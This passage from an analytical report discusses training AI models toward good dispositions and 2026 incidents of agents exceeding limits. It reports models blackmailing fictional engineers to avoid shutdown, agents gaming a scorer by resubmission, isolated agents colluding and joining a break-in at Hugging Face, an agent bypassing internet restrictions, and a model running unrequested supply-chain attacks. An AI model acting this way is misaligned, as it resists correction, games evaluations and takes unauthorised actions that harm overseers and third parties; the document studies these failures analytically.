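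(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, a measure that rewards improvement on every test. A method that achieved 40% on two tests and 0% on a third would have an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

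For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved conduct on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misconduct in longer conversations in almost every case. Training against only one test did not produce improvements that carried over. As with the coin, the training had to vary in ways that separated the intended disposition from a shortcut.

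The agents' best methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Claude Sonnet 5 also created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

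This is good evidence that training can instil dispositions that hold up in new tests, provided that developers know which failure they are looking for and can measure it. However, Chen and colleagues examined the dispositions in new tests and larger models but used the ability tests only to check for damage to the models' abilities, so their results still fall short of the fair comparison. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the stage at which Soares and Yudkowsky's argument implies that trouble should be expected.

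### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

Acting as an autonomous agent is a harder test for a model than answering short questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) recounts how Anthropic's researchers had already seen models from several companies blackmail fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes newer failures in test scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

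A failure of this kind affected a real company in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

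That motive looks more like a disposition that generalized than one that failed to. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, so an interest in how scoring works would be a natural result. The missing disposition was respect for the limits of the task. OpenAI may have trained it in ordinary work, in which case it did not carry over to an evaluation where the task was to hack. Or training may never have rewarded it in tasks where the goal was to break in. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how reliably the same models stayed within such limits in situations close to their training.

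OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The word "reliably" suggests that it often did, which fits a partly trained disposition better than an absent one. Earlier in September, an agent in another OpenAI training run had got around a restriction on internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

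Disposition is hard to separate from ability in such cases. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the earlier GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with some of its safeguards off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra may have been more inclined to exceed its assignment or merely better at finishing attacks that both models tried. Counting failed attempts as well would help distinguish these explanations.
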